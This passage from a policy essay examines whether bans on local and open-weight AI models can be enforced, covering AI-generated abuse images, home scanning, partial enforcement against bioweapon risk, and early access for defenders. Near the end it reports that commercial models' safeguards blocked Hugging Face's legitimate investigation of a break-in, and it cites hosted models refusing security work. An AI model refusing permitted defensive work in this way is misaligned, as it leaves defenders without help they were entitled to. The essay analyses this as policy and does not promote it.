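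The government argued that offenders could use these images to groom children, that the images could make abuse seem normal, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who possess real photographs. The Seventh Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected each argument. Two of the three judges added that AI had made the problem much worse since 2002, and asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

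The ruling doesn't protect people who alter photographs of real children or who send images to others. It also didn't decide whether Anderegg had a right to make the images at home, so prosecutors can still try to convict him of producing them, even though the Constitution allows him to keep them.

*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) points out that Britain has no real equivalent of this constitutional protection. Britain criminalizes possession of such images even when no real child appears in them, and the new offence also covers the tool. An American law against possessing the tool would face an argument based on *Stanley*. A court might reject that argument because *Stanley* concerned films that a man watched at home, while a model can produce new material to send to other people.

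### Why companies comply

A company that runs a banned model takes a larger risk than a person at home. Its employees can report it, auditors may check its software, and customers may ask in a contract which models it uses. A firm with a $50 million Pentagon contract would be foolish to risk it to save a few thousand dollars on AI. Companies also have more to lose from bad publicity.

Officials can therefore influence companies without banning anything. Just Security reports that after K3's launch, they considered disclosure requirements and informal pressure on companies that used Chinese models, including appearances before hostile congressional committees. An executive would take such a threat seriously, but a hobbyist has little reason to expect to be called before Congress.

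The same pressure can be expensive for harmless businesses. Schnapper-Casteras cites a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. If the government banned Chinese models, many of these companies would have to rebuild their products.

Some people would obey a ban because it was the law, but others would weigh the penalty against the chance of getting caught. A 20-year sentence would do little to deter someone who thinks that chance is close to zero. The music industry's lawsuits could at least frighten file-sharers because the companies could see and identify them. A government would find it much harder to bring cases regularly against people who use models offline.

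### What enforcement in every home would require

To enforce a general ban, a state would need some way to find users who share nothing. It could combine several methods.

| Method | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from internet providers | Connections to model-sharing sites, very large downloads | Copies on disks, downloads through a VPN |
| Investigators on torrents | People downloading or sharing a listed file | People who have finished, or who used another source |
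| Scanning software on every computer | Unaltered copies of listed files, and perhaps some altered ones | Computers without the scanner |
| Searches of homes | Files on devices that police can unlock | People whom police have no reason to suspect |

Websites now encrypt most traffic, so an internet provider can usually tell that a customer connected to Hugging Face, but not which model the customer downloaded. It could notice a download as large as K3, but a compressed copy of Qwen3.8 27B is smaller than many video games.

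Scanning software would be more thorough, but also much more intrusive. Apple announced a limited version in 2021, in which iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that other pictures be added to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A scanner for local models would go further, because it would have to examine files that their owner had never tried to send anywhere.

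A scanner would also have to recognize altered models, which would cause false alarms. Suppose a government scans 100 million computers, 50,000 of which contain a banned model. The scanner finds 90% of those 50,000 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would report 45,000 people who have the model and about 100,000 who don't. These numbers are illustrative, but any search for something rare has this problem. The police would have to search all 145,000 homes or drop most of the cases.

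American police would also face a legal obstacle, because they normally need a warrant to search a home. To get one, they must show a judge some reason to expect evidence of a crime there, and a user who stays offline gives them no such reason. Dropbox could report what it found on its own servers, but a company that scanned home computers on the government's orders would look much more like an agent of the police, so a court would be more likely to require a warrant.

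Supporters of stricter enforcement can point to the spread of AI-generated abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such images, identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The count includes only images that reached a place where analysts could find them. It may also have risen partly because analysts looked harder.

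The two judges who wrote separately in Anderegg's case also warned that investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and that an offender can make a photograph of a real child look computer-generated. This is a strong argument for punishing people who spread the images, and a weaker one for banning possession, which would let police act before an image spreads. It is less certain that private possession leads people to abuse children. The court cited a US Sentencing Commission study in which 43.9% of people convicted of possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct. But that figure covers only people whom police caught, and the commission had earlier reported that most research did not find that viewing such images, without other risk factors, causes sex offences.

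The case for searching homes in advance is strongest for biological weapons, because the first visible sign of misuse could be an outbreak. But someone planning an attack could avoid the scanner by using an old computer without it or by replacing the operating system on a new one. The government would be reading the files of millions of people who left the scanner on, and the person it most wanted to find would probably not be among them.

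## When is it enough to reduce use without ending it?

Some people would keep running a local model at home after a ban, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Sexual deepfakes and fraud hurt one victim at a time, so each person who gives up the model prevents some harm. But one person might be enough to cause an engineered pandemic, even if everyone else obeyed the ban.

### Harms that grow with use

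Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model, and enforcement reduces that to 1,000. (The numbers here and in later examples are invented unless a source is given.) If each person makes 20 deepfakes a year, the yearly total falls 90%, from 200,000 to 20,000. Enforcement doesn't help the remaining victims, but there are far fewer of them.

The benefit is smaller if the heaviest users are the ones who stay. If the most active tenth of users made half of the pictures and everyone else stopped, the number of users would fall by 90% but the number of pictures would fall by only 50%. This could easily happen with local models, because a person can make any number of pictures after one download. *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, which together had just under 15 million downloads.

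Websites that undress people in photographs seem to have a larger audience. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), such sites received over 40 million unique visitors a month. About a quarter of the traffic to the ten largest sites came from search engines, so removing these sites from search results could prevent many visits. But just over half came from people who went directly to the sites.

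Enforcement doesn't seem to have reduced traffic to deepfake sites so far. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to the publication Indicator. It partly blames technology companies that still sell the sites advertising and other services. A government that wanted fewer deepfakes would probably achieve more by pressuring those companies than by looking for people with local models.

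### Harms that need only one success

When one person could cause a disaster, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one person succeeds. If each of N people has an independent chance p of causing the disaster, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Each person's chance of causing a disaster | Chance of at least one with 10,000 people | Chance of at least one with 1,000 people |
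|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |

If 10,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, they would cause ten on average. If nine-tenths of them gave up, the remaining 1,000 would cause one on average, and at least one disaster would still be more likely than not. Preventing nine disasters would be a great achievement if society could survive them, but not if the first one ended civilization.

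If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, enforcement reduces the overall risk by about 90%, almost exactly as it did with deepfakes. So it is wrong to dismiss partial enforcement just because one person could cause a catastrophe. Partial enforcement fails mainly when causing a catastrophe is so easy that the remaining people would still be likely to cause one.

The risk also builds up if people keep trying. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) modeled how long a civilization would last if many of its members could destroy it. In an example from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), 2,755 people or organizations each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization. The chance of such a plague would reach 50% after 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% chance per year instead,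 it would reach 50% after 4.2 years.

### If the most capable people stay

The table assumes that the people who continue are no more able or determined than those who give up. After Tornado Cash was sanctioned, hackers were less willing than ordinary users to stop using it, which suggests that this assumption is wrong.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people are skilled and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, while the other 9,900 each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 10.4%. If enforcement makes 9,000 unskilled people give up, the chance falls only to 9.6%. Stopping 90 of the skilled people instead would reduce it to 2%.

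Biology may be different, because AI could make unskilled people capable. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that if AI taught people laboratory skills and helped them plan an attack, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, unless governments or companies took further precautions.

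The number of capable people thus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people, most of whom lack advanced training in biology, are much less likely to attempt an attack than people with laboratory doctorates. They still account for much of the added risk, so keeping a dangerous model away from beginners could be worthwhile even if experts got it.

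The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range for the higher figure of 0.15% to about 13%. Unlike a casual user, a beginner who wants to kill thousands of people will not give up when a download page disappears. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) distinguishes extremists who want to use the threat of a pandemic for blackmail from zealots who want mass death. He thinks governments can deter the extremists to some extent, but not the zealots.

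### What can defenders do with more time?

A restriction that can't permanently stop a model from spreading may still delay its spread. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't keep a dangerous capability scarce forever.

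Toner argues that the best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any particular level of ability falls quickly. A state that wanted to keep a certain hacking ability from criminals would at first have to watch a few large data centers, but eventually gaming computers. She supports short delays but thinks an indefinite ban would become more intrusive and less effective.

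*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to model releases. A model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable later if society becomes better able to withstand its misuse.

Organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a software flaw, up from 32 the year before, according to a Verizon report covered by CyberScoop. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 and found that they had completely fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers were known to exploit, down from 38% the year before.

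Attackers now exploit software flaws sooner. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 they began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after a patch came out. By 2025, they were starting about seven days before the patch, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Delaying an AI model does nothing about flaws that attackers already use, but it can give defenders time to find other flaws first.

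Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners before any public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Volunteers who maintain free software had more trouble keeping up. By May 22, Anthropic had told them about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. That number was low partly because many of the reports were recent. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

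The backlog was still large about five months after the project began. By then the project had produced 26,153 findings, but only about 2,500 had reached the people who could fix them, because someone first had to check each one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records, although the company's dashboard gave the number as 421, and even that would be only about a sixth of the 2,500.

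Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The records apparently leave out repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own products, and the number of findings includes minor flaws and false alarms. But both his figures and Anthropic's show that finding flaws had become much faster than checking and repairing them. Extra months would help more if someone also paid for more people to check and repair flaws.

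### Preparing for a pandemic

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measure of how quickly countries are building biological defenses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that US drug approval is too slow for a biological emergency and recommends a network of factories ready to make treatments.

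Even a very fast vaccine could come too late. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt pointed out that the omicron variant of the coronavirus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing, which is how long some governments and companies hope to take to develop and approve a new vaccine. He therefore wants countries to prepare defenses that work against many viruses, such as comfortable respirators for essential workers and lights that kill germs in the air. Delaying a model's publication would help only if governments used the time to buy and install these defenses. If that takes years, as Amodei fears, a delay of a few months would not be enough.

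Screening orders for synthetic DNA might take less time to introduce, since some suppliers already do it. An attacker with a local model may still need to buy DNA from a company, which can refuse the order whatever model they used. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. But when he wrote in 2022, buyers could easily find suppliers outside the industry group whose members screened orders.

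The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* suggests that a combination of measures could work well. In its survey, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA screening and leading models had closed weights and better protection against jailbreaks.

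According to one forecast, these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk without stopping every attacker. But the forecast doesn't separate the effect of closed weights from that of screening. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance.

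### Restrictions can delay defenders too

Defenders also need capable models. In July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked much of Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Fortune (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The work took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the credentials in those records to another company. A US ban on using Chinese models would have taken away that option.

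Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue that safeguards on closed models can weaken security. That conclusion is fair, although Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case doesn't show that defenders need every powerful model to be public. By May 2026, Anthropic had begun letting approved security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, but a small company may not think to apply before it is attacked.

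*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically compares how restricting an AI model affects attackers and defenders. Skilled attackers may be able to steal the model or find a foreign substitute, while small defenders have to wait. If attackers usually find a substitute before defenders do, the restriction gives them an advantage. It may still be worthwhile, because it also delays opportunists, who have few other ways to get a comparable model. Commey notes that nobody has measured how long any of these groups would take to get one, or how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

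One solution is to give defenders a model before everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes small groups of trusted defenders who would develop new protections together. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues compared early access with immediate release and with withholding the model from both sides. They modeled a race in which defenders must find a flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find and exploit the flaw. Early access worked best because it gave defenders a better model than the attackers had. However, the estimates of how much AI helps each side came from a panel of language models, not from observed attacks.

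How much early access helps depends on how fast defenders can use it. In Commey's model, defenders benefit only if they finish their protections before the public release and before skilled attackers get a substitute. The chance that they finish in time is d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)w)), where d and a are the average yearly rates at which defenders finish and attackers get a substitute, and w is the length of early access in years. The table uses Commey's illustrative average of 1.05 years for attackers and invented times for defenders.

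| Average time defenders need | One month of early access | Six months of early access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 74% |
| 2 years | 4% | 18% |

Defenders who need two years on average to prepare would succeed only about a third of the time even if the model were never released publicly, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. A longer delay therefore can't fully make up for slow preparation.

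Early access also helps only the defenders who receive it. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that restricted access to a leading cyber model left African organizations unprotected. It cites the developers' forecast that similar unrestricted models would spread within 6 to 12 months, but says Africa would need years to build up the necessary staff, computing power and funding. It recommends that African countries join international arrangements for sharing threat information, which they could do much sooner.
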